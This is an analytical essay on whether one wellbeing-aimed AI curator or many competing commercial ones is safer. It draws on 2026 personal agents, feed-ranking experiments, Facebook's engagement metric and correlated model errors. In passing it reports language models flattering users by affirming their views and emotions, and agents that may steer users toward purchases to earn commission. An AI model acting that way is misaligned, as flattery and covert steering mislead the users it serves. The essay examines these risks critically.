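# Should one AI or many competing AIs curate human attention?

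## The two arrangements and what it means for one to be safer

A curator is a system that selects and orders what a person sees. Social media feeds, search engines and AI assistants are all curators, and AI now does much of the selecting. A single AI system, built to serve people's wellbeing, could curate for everyone. Alternatively, many AI systems could compete for users, roughly as they do in 2026. Which arrangement is safer depends on what the curators aim at, how they fail, and what "safer" means.

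### Why some curation is unavoidable

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) argue in *Push and Pull* that once the internet passes a certain scale, people cannot do without curation, and whoever controls it gains influence over them. Adding more material can even make the internet less useful if the tools for searching it do not improve as well. A person who refuses one curator still has to rely on some other form of curation, since even a feed that shows the newest posts first follows a rule about what to put on top.

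Most curators work in much the same way. They give each candidate item a score for the particular user, sort the items by score, and lay them out so that the top ones catch the eye. Wojtowicz and colleagues write the value of the resulting list to the user as a weighted sum:

U = δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂ + δ₃u₃ + …

Here u₁ is how much the first item in the list is worth to the user, u₂ is how much the second is worth, and so on. Each weight δ is how much attention that position gets. A common choice for position n is δₙ = 1/log₂(n + 1), which gives first place a weight of 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place 0.33. An item worth 6 to the user therefore contributes 6 in first place but only 2 in seventh. For some displays a cutoff is more realistic, where the first few items get full weight and the rest get none. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest this for an AI-written answer, which people presumably read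 whole. A cutoff also fits an assistant that sends a few notifications a day, because the user doesn't see the items that miss the cut.

This procedure does not specify what the score should measure. Many services could use engagement, meaning measured behavior such as clicks, viewing time and replies. A curator could instead have a wellbeing objective, a target meant to track how well a person's life goes. Engagement is easier to record than wellbeing, but the two can differ sharply. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the examples of attentional addiction and people looking for information they can use to harm themselves.

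Advertisers, influencers and public agencies also try to influence what the ranking shows people. Because attention is limited, what they promote tends to crowd out something the user would rather have seen. A curator that takes money from them has to please them as well as its users.

### Personal agents in 2026

In 2026 curation moved into a new mass-market product, the personal agent, an AI assistant that acts on a person's behalf, often without waiting for a request. OpenAI launched its agent, Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened Dots to those paying $20, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses that include watching for apartment listings that match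 the user's budget and noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. Both are curation because the agent selects what to bring to the user's attention. Unlike a search engine, it can do this without a query. The technology reporter Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes getting notifications from a Dot after only setting it up.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched its rival agent, Muse, in the same month. Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said about a quarter of those who had set Muse up used it daily, as Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ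 Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. Just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data from a few weeks after the launch, described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

Dots can draw on a larger pool of potential users. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers among about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), though that is only a rough ceiling on the number of Dots users. Ordinary chatbots still reach far more people than personal agents do, but Сизов reports that Meta is building capacity to serve over a billion people with Muse within a few years. Colville (2026), in an advocacy piece, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, writes that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have also released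 personal agents since the middle of the year, and that each company wants to own the single interface through which people shop, follow the news, deal with government and talk to their friends.

An agent in that position can act for the person using it (a user agent) or for the company whose content or goods are on offer (a platform agent). In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) illustrate the difference with two human intermediaries, a lawyer, who should represent one client, and a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between two parties. They class today's online platforms as self-serving go-betweens, and they expect agents controlled by the same companies to be self-serving by default too.

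Real products fall somewhere in between. Muse runs errands for its user, but Meta plans to fund it with a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), so Meta earns more when the user buys more. Constantin reports that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising, which removes one motive for steering the user but leaves the commission in place. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, sees a possible conflict of interest, since a digital butler that works well ends up standing between its user and everything the user buys. OpenAI charges Dots users a subscription, so its income depends primarily on people renewing, which gives it a different commercial motive.

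### Two differences in one comparison

Under the first arrangement, one AI system with a wellbeing objective curates for a whole population. Under the second, several companies run commercial curators with goals of their own, and each person picks among them. The arrangements differ in both the number of curators and the curators' goals. Varying these separately gives four combinations.

| | Goal: wellbeing | Goal: engagement |
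|---|---|---|
| **One curator** | A single system ranks everything for everyone by its estimated benefit to the user | A single system ranks everything for everyone by expected clicks and viewing time |
| **Many curators** | Rival systems each rank by benefit to the user, with different ideas of what benefits people | Rival systems each rank by expected clicks and viewing time |

A fair comparison changes either the number of curators or their goal and holds the other fixed. Comparing the two cells of a column shows the effect of the number, and comparing the two cells of a row shows the effect of the goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that average wellbeing is 8 out of 10 under either one or many wellbeing curators, but 3 under one engagement curator and 5 under many. One aligned system then beats many commercial ones by 8 to 5. That advantage comes entirely from the goal, since having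 one curator instead of many makes no difference when the goal is wellbeing and lowers the average by two points when the goal is engagement.

The opposite comparison can mislead just as easily. Kapoor and colleagues compare platform agents under concentrated corporate control with user-controlled agents in an open market. They may well be right to prefer the open market, but the two cases differ in whom the agent serves as well as in how many companies control the agents, so the gain can't all be attributed to competition. Colville's comparison is cleaner because private companies run the agents in both scenarios, which differ in whether users can easily leave for a rival. Colville expects less abuse when they can.

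The right-hand column is also a simplification. A company funded by commissions wants purchases more than hours of use, and one funded by subscriptions wants renewals. In the table, "engagement" stands for the broader class of commercial goals that may differ from what is good for the user.

Comparing across the diagonal can still be reasonable, because the number of curators may shape their goals. If rivalry for attention drives every company toward engagement, many wellbeing curators cannot last, and the lower left cell is empty in practice. If a company without rivals loses its reason to treat people well, as Colville argues, the upper left cell, a single wellbeing curator, becomes doubtful. But these are claims about cause and effect that need their own evidence, so including a goal in the description of each arrangement assumes what has to be shown.

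The word "aligned" biases the comparison further because it describes a system that has achieved its aim, while "commercial" describes only a motive. A fair comparison would be between real companies and a real wellbeing system, one that measures wellbeing imperfectly and whose operators make mistakes and come under pressure.

### How many curators a person has

When several curators compete, the outcome depends on how they respond to one another. Economists analyze such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two apps each decide whether to send late-night alerts. If neither does, each earns 5. If only one does, it earns 7 by drawing users away, and the other earns 2. If both do, each earns 3. Whatever its rival does, an app earns more by sending alerts (7 against 5, or 3 against 2), so both send them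 and earn 3, although each could have had 5. An equilibrium can thus be bad for everyone in it, but it can also be good. If users dropped any app that woke them at night, the equilibrium would be for neither app to send alerts.

A market can offer many curators even if each person uses only one. People who multi-home use several competing services at once, while people who single-home rely on one. Kapoor and colleagues note that people can still get what they read and watch from different platforms, which gives them at least some variety. An agent that browsed all those platforms for a user would decide both what the user saw and how it was presented. Even if six companies offered such agents, a person who used only one would have, for most purposes, a single curator, and lock-in could keep it that way. Several products can also run on the same underlying model, so having different brands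 does not guarantee independent judgments.

### Four tests of safety

Safety can mean at least four things here: average wellbeing, the worst case, how easily people find and correct errors, and who holds power. An arrangement may do well on one test and badly on another, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Whether someone would give up some average wellbeing to limit the worst case depends on whether they fear rare catastrophes or find them far-fetched. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about which arrangement is safer.

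Average wellbeing is how well people's lives go, averaged across everyone the curators serve. It doesn't count hours of use, so a curator that people spend less time with may score higher. An average can also hide a severe harm to one person if 99 others each benefit slightly.

The worst case is measured by how many people suffer at the same time when curators fail, how severely they suffer, and whether they recover. Suppose that any curator has a 1% chance each year of a fault that harms all its users. If one curator serves everyone, there is a 1% chance each year that everyone suffers. If ten independent curators each serve a tenth of the population, the expected number of victims is the same, but the chance that everyone suffers in the same year drops to one in a hundred billion billion, while the chance that at least some people suffer rises to nearly 10%. The two arrangements therefore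 differ on the test of the worst case but not on the test of average wellbeing. These probabilities assume that the curators fail independently, and curators built on the same model may not.

Error correction covers both noticing that a curator has gone wrong and repairing it. Ortiz describes a new view in the ChatGPT app that lets users monitor, stop or redirect their Dots' tasks. This helps with what an agent does but much less with what it leaves out, because nobody can object to an apartment listing they never saw. A second curator might have shown the listing, which favors having many. But when one system serves everyone, a single repair reaches everyone.

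The test of power concerns who can change what people see and who can stop them. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the concentration of such power (how few people control how many), its degree (how much the affected decisions matter) and its scope (how wide a range of actions it covers). A curator that only picks songs gives its owner little power, but the owner gains a great deal if it also picks the news, the doctor and the groceries, even if that power has never been misused. An operator who runs a single curator kindly, but whom nobody can overrule, could pass the test of average wellbeing and still fail the test of power, because a new owner or a change of heart could alter what a whole population sees.

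## How a system would optimize for wellbeing and how the measure fails

Nobody can observe wellbeing directly while a person scrolls, so a wellbeing curator has to rank content by a score its operator builds from data a computer can record. Whether the ranking helps people depends on how closely that score matches how much they actually benefit.

### From signals to a score

The easiest signals to collect are behavioral. Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that in April 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for what people's behavior suggests they want. A system can instead ask people what they want, which gives their stated preferences.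 Milli and colleagues did this by asking users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

An operator can also ask users broader questions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that ranks posts by the user's answers to a questionnaire about personal values, and another that lets the user set a slider from -1 to 1 for each value. The paper acknowledges that the values people hold may not match what they want in a feed. How the operator asks also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. Among participants who entered their wishes by hand in a structured format, the figures were 33% and 28%.

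Outcomes months later, such as loneliness or symptoms of depression, are the closest measures of wellbeing. They also take the longest to appear, and it is very hard to trace a bad month back to one post.

Most users never answer a survey, and no user rates every item. The operator therefore trains a model on the answers it has and uses it to predict the missing ones, largely from behavior. A score built on surveys thus still leans on clicks. Each item then gets a total:

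score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

Each P is a prediction, such as the chance that this user will reply or will say the post was worth seeing, and each w is the weight the operator gives it. Data can improve the predictions, but choosing the weights also requires judging how much a reply is worth compared with a satisfied survey answer, which no amount of data can settle.

To check the score, companies run A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the new ranking while the rest keep the old one. If the company compares the groups by engagement, a ranking that raises engagement will pass whether or not it helps anyone. A two-week test may also capture a passing reaction, because users take about three months to adjust to a changed algorithm, according to industry experience cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026).

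### Why good intentions are not enough

A party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, so the host can't tell from the eating alone whether to refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of a platform that is run solely to benefit its users but has data only on what they do.

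In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After every item, the impulsive side takes the user straight to the next one with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Time spent elsewhere would be worth W per item.

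While the reflective side is interested, the user views 1/(1 - q) items on average and gains v - W from each. Once that interest has gone, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another p/(1 - p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. The user's expected net benefit S and session length T are therefore:

S = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

T = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app. If S would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows results for v = 2 and W = 1.

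| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two sessions each contain ten items, but one gives the user a benefit of 10 and the other gives none. A company that records only session length would count both as equally successful. If it kept making the content more moreish, engagement would rise until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement always gives the user a net benefit of exactly zero.

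Moreishness isn't always bad, though, because gripping content may also be better. Suppose the value of an item rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The user's benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and engagement is a good guide over that range. Above 0.5 the benefit falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions are longest at nearly 14 items. The company would need to know the point at which the benefit starts to fall, and it can't learn that from session lengths.

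The company in the model has no profit motive, so removing that motive can't fix the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a well-meaning outsider who re-ranked a feed using only behavioral data would have the same problem. The same applies to a single wellbeing curator or any number of competing ones. The model may even understate the problem for such curators, since its users correctly foresee how a visit will go and leave when it stops being worthwhile. Real people who misjudge this could stay, and then the company wouldn't get even the late warning of users leaving.

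### Noise and bias

Surveys and other signals can reduce the problem, but they contain errors of their own, and ranking picks out the errors along with the value. Suppose that the true value of items follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the score adds an independent error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of an item with a given score is then:

expected value = score × (variance of true value)/(variance of true value + variance of error)

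For an item scoring 3, this gives 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5. The other 1.5 is, on average, measurement error. Items at the top of the list will therefore be worth less, on average, than their scores. The order is still the best available, because a higher score always means a higher expected value. Averaging four independent readings cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises the expected value of an item scoring 3 to 2.4.

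A systematic bias does more damage. Suppose posts that provoke outrage get 2 extra points regardless of their true value. An outrage post scoring 3 would have scored 1 without the bonus, so its expected value is 0.5. A calm post scoring 2.5 ranks lower, even though its expected value is 1.25. Taking more readings doesn't remove the bias, because every reading includes the same 2 points. Stricter selection raises the share of outrage posts in the feed. If they are 10% of the pool, they make up about 61% of the posts scoring above 3 and about 79% of those scoring above 4.

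Engagement seems to have a bias of this kind. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm put first for each of 806 users and compared them with the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of the usual spread), and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24 SD. They left users feeling worse about their political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

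*How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (Stanford University, 2026) describes a later audit that compared posts with the values 715 X users had stated in a survey. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with, and to X's ranking giving replies particular weight. 404 Media (2026) reported that the pattern was stronger for Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

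AI assistants may have a different bias. Language models endorse users' judgments and affirm their emotions about 45% more often than people do in similar situations, according to research that the Centre for Future Generations cites in *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*. If users rate such agreement highly, an operator that measured wellbeing by ratings would give flattery the 2 extra points.

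### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to move to a better target in 2018. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the feed would do more to connect people and less to have them consume media in isolation. According to Gizmodo, Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as putting users' "happiness and health" first. Citing internal documents, Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company also wanted to quickly reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares in late 2017.

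Facebook's new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), gave points for what people did with a post. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and an RSVP to an event earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, which could contain as few as five different words, earned 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

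An example with invented probabilities shows how such weights can affect ranking. A family photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5. A provocative political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a significant comment scores 0.02 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.22. If the political post comes from a member of the same group, its score is halved to 0.61, which is still higher than the photo's. The photo ranks first only if the post comes from a stranger, because that multiplier lowers the post's score to 0.37.

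Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that who was interacting mattered more to them than the type of interaction. But it also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. To that extent, the scale measured what would keep people posting. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with no added text counted as much as five likes. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document mentions no survey about the content of posts or comments. Facebook put the first version together in little more than a month, though it ran three tests before launch.

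The change succeeded by Facebook's usual measures. Interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on News Feed all rose during 2018, according to a 2019 internal note. Mosseri had told CNN at the launch that Facebook was slightly overvaluing time spent, so the increase in it was weak evidence of wellbeing. The effects also varied by country. In India the metric reduced daily use on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries.

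Less than a year after the launch, an internal memo reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. The same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. Company researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares (The Wall Street Journal, 2021), and data scientists warned of unhealthy side effects on politics and news. Several European political parties told Facebook they had become more negative to suit the new ranking.

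Facebook revised the formula repeatedly. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, indicates that health and civic posts may have counted for less from spring 2020. The company had already cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced internally that it would reduce the value to zero. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Staff considered public relations as well as wellbeing. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which they chose between 0 and 0.5 points for anger after asking the communications team which would be easier to defend in public.

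How much harm the change did is still in dispute. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that it was no "sea change", because the company had already ranked by likes, comments and shares. Facebook also blamed partisan divisions on history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. In 2019 the tracking company NewsWhip reported that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated Facebook pages, but Nieman Lab cautioned that such content might have risen without the algorithm's help. The internal findings are good evidence that the metric rewarded anger, but much weaker evidence of how much anger it added to Facebook, since measuring that requires a comparison with similar users who kept the old ranking.

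### What happened when researchers changed the ranking

Randomized experiments provide such comparisons. Researchers can run them without the platforms' help, often with browser extensions that rearrange or filter a feed before the user sees it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then varied how many of them people saw on X. The experiment lasted ten days and had 1,256 volunteers, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. Polarization fell among users who saw fewer of these posts and rose among those who saw more. Stray and colleagues put the reduction at 2.1 points on a 100-point scale that compares people's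 warmth toward the two parties.

A second team built its own feeds on the social network Bluesky. It randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). Compared with a newest-first feed, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed reduced the reach of extreme and very frequent posters. Its users saw less toxic content than the engagement group, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so a company tracking only those numbers would have noticed little difference.

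In the largest experiment, Stray and colleagues followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five "prosocial" ones. Some moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Others added reliable news, posts that defied political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both parties. Across all five, political polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on the warmth scale, which is roughly how much it rises in the United States in an average two and a half years. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues infer that some platforms could do more good at no commercial cost.

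Users' wellbeing, however, did not measurably change, and they reported a slightly worse experience of the platforms (by 0.038 SD). Adding news was among the best ways to reduce polarization, but it also produced the largest drop in reported experience that Stray and colleagues highlight (0.068 SD). Making a feed more prosocial evidently doesn't always make it more pleasant. The experiment may understate what a platform could achieve, because it did not change feeds on phones and could not change what other people posted.

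In a smaller experiment, hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health, which should worry anyone designing a wellbeing score. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, some of whom had a browser extension that hid posts and comments a classifier labeled toxic. After six weeks, these users' symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD higher than the control group's, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so the harm seems to have come from removing toxic posts in particular. Loneliness also rose by 0.34 SD. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and the researchers suspect that the filter removed signs of what people close to the user were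 talking and arguing about.

This experiment had a modest sample, and the larger one, in which a ranking moved toxic posts down without hiding them, found no effect on wellbeing. Neither supports the assumption that removing toxic posts makes readers feel better, although less toxicity would have looked like a safe component of any wellbeing score. Leaving a platform altogether may improve wellbeing, since Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which people who gave up Facebook for four weeks reported slightly higher wellbeing.

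Ranking by stated preference has had less testing of this kind. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to their own liking, and their feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds kept a similar level of exposure to opposing views, despite a common worry that people would shut them out. However, the paper notes that 30% of those interviewed were political independents. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed from users' ratings of tweets. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more of what users already agreed with. Nobody used that feed, so its effect on wellbeing is unknown.

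### Disagreement about wellbeing

Better measurement would not solve the problem, because people disagree about what to measure. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a good life means feeling good, getting what one wants on reflection, or having certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not one wants them. The same ranking can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A curator that minimized symptoms of depression would be closest to the first view, and one that followed stated preferences would be closest to the second. Adding reliable news to people's feeds even though they enjoy the feeds less as a result makes most sense on the third.

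A score for a reader's wellbeing also leaves out effects on other people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stress that toxic content does real harm, and cite evidence that reducing hateful posts can reduce hate crimes offline. If hiding a post makes its reader a little lonelier but protects someone it targets, the score records only the reader's loneliness.

Averages can also hide harm. The Centre for Future Generations argues that studies of "screen time" combine very different people, content and habits, so they should be expected to find a small average effect even if some users are seriously harmed. It cites the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died from self-harm. In her last six months, platforms had served her more than 2,100 items about depression, self-harm and suicide.

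The charge of paternalism is more basic, since it would apply even to a perfect measure of wellbeing. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, compares AI that steers people toward wellbeing with "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that alter what people choose without removing any option. A standard example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus fears that nudging by AI across most of life would become "autocomplete for life", in which people's priorities are less and less their own. People who all follow the same guidance would also stop trying things out and learning from one another's results.

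Koralus discusses a defense of nudges by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that no way of presenting a choice is neutral. A pension form, for example, must either set a default or force people to decide. Sunstein also holds that some nudges are morally required, and that officials must use them openly and without manipulation. Koralus answers that wording makes little difference to many choices, and that where it does matter, its influence can fade with experience. An unplanned presentation also differs from one designed to steer, just as an old city that grew gradually differs from one that a planner laid out.

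Sunstein's point is stronger for feeds than for most choices, since every feed has to put something first. Ranking by engagement isn't neutral, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model it favors the user's impulsive half. But the fact that some order is unavoidable doesn't entitle an operator to choose the order according to its own view of a good life.

William Brady, who led the Bluesky study, told Kellogg Insight that the team made no top-down decision about content and only evened out how much each user was heard. This answers part of the objection. But Northwestern describes the same feed as also making toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely, and somebody had to decide what counted as toxic or constructive.

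A curator that follows the user's own considered wishes is easier to defend against the charge of paternalism. A friend who takes away the chips because someone asked them to is not being paternalistic. This defense weakens as the operator moves from what users say they want to what a symptom questionnaire suggests is good for them, and it depends on who can change the target later. Koralus would prefer AI that asks people questions and helps them reason toward their own answers. That suits a decision about a career or a medical treatment, but for the hundreds of small choices in a day's feed it would use up the attention that curation is supposed to save. Koralus accepts that people can't deliberate about everything. Most of what a curator shows will therefore rest on a default set by someone other than the user.

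## What happens when everyone depends on the same system

As the example of a 1% fault showed, having many equally reliable curators leaves each person's risk unchanged but makes it much rarer for everyone to be harmed at once. How much safer that is depends on the kind of harm and on whether the curators fail independently.

### One curator or ten

Suppose each curator has a 5% chance each year of a fault that harms all its users. The table compares one curator for everyone with ten that each serve a tenth of the population and fail independently.

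| | One curator | Ten independent curators |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of people harmed | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of harm to everyone | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Chance of harm to more than half | 5% | About 1 in 360,000 |
| Chance of harm to anyone at all | 5% | 40% |

If damage is proportional to the number of people harmed, the two arrangements do the same damage on average. But people who escape a failure often limit the damage to those who don't. If an assistant sends a tenth of a city toward a flooded road, neighbors with other assistants can warn them, but nobody can if the whole city got the same directions. A simple model of this has damage grow with the square of the share harmed, so that harming everyone is 100 times as bad as harming a tenth. Expected damage is then 0.05 with one curator and 0.007 with ten. To match the ten, a single curator would have to fail only about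 a seventh as often as each of them does. An operator that put ten companies' testing budgets into one product might achieve part of that reduction.

The result depends heavily on the curators failing independently. If p is the chance that a curator fails, n is the number of curators and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then:

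expected damage = p/n + (1 - 1/n)(p² + ρp(1 - p))

With ten curators and a correlation of 0.6, this gives 0.033, so most of the benefit is lost. Adding more curators of the same kind barely helps, since even a thousand would only lower the figure to 0.031. Two curators that fail for unrelated reasons do better, at 0.026.

For some harms, one failure is enough to cause all the damage. An assistant might explain to a single user how to make a dangerous pathogen, or a false rumor might reach only a tenth of a bank's customers and still start a run that ruins the bank. In these cases, ten independent curators are much riskier than one. If each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 40%. Similarity between curators then reduces the risk, because if all ten always failed together, the chance would drop back to 5%.

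Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the pairwise correlation also can't determine how often every system fails at once. Two invented cases with ten curators illustrate this. In the first, all ten run on the same supplier's model in six years out of ten, so they work or fail together, and in the other four years they fail independently. In the second, a wave of fabricated videos arrives in 8% of years and independently fools each curator with a probability of 62%, and nothing goes wrong in the remaining years. In both cases, each curator fails about 5% of the time and the pairwise correlation is 0.6. But all ten fail at once in 3% of years with the shared supplier and in only 0.07% with the videos. Someone who mainly fears a total failure therefore needs to know what the curators have in common, which an average correlation doesn't show.

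### How similar the mistakes of different models are

Many of the assistants and agents that now curate run on language models, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both missed, although the companies have announced no direct link between the two models.

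Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This weakens the case for relying on competition to produce variety, because companies that compete on accuracy may be making their products more alike.

More recent tests show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, which suggests that all the models fail some problems for a common reason. But 5.2% is only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key could inflate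 the figure.

Agreement on a wrong answer is a different quantity from the ρ in the formula. Published correlations vary widely with the task:

| Study | What the models did | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judged other models' answers | 0.24 |
| Chen, harder questions | Answered exam questions | 0.38 |
| Chen, easier mixed questions | Answered exam questions | 0.46 |
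| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecast events | 0.77 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the lowest figure. Two copies of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 in that study, so using different models helped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, reports the highest. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Chen's figures are the closest match to ρ because they count each answer as right or wrong. Putting them into the formula gives an expected damage of 0.024 to 0.027 for ten curators. On that evidence, ten different models would cut the damage roughly in half, whereas ten independent ones would cut it to a seventh. But these are errors on exam questions, and a feed that goes wrong for a whole year could have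 quite different causes.

Buying from different companies also does little to ensure variety. Chen found correlations only slightly higher within a company than between companies (0.53 against 0.46 on the easier questions). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared models from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family, and found that a large Qwen model's errors were more like those of a Gemma model than those of a small Qwen model. The useful difference was between a model that tended to withhold a verdict and one that tended to give one. The experiment compared only six set-ups, but it suggests that counting brands would be a poor way for a regulator to measure variety.

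Two products can also share a component. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how this affects shared failures by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three should fail the same 0.1%. If all three actually fail the same 2%, the ratio is 20. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Training only a thin layer on top of the shared model produced more uniform failures than retraining the model itself. Two agents that run on one company's model may therefore fail together less often than their shared origin suggests, if their developers change the model substantially.

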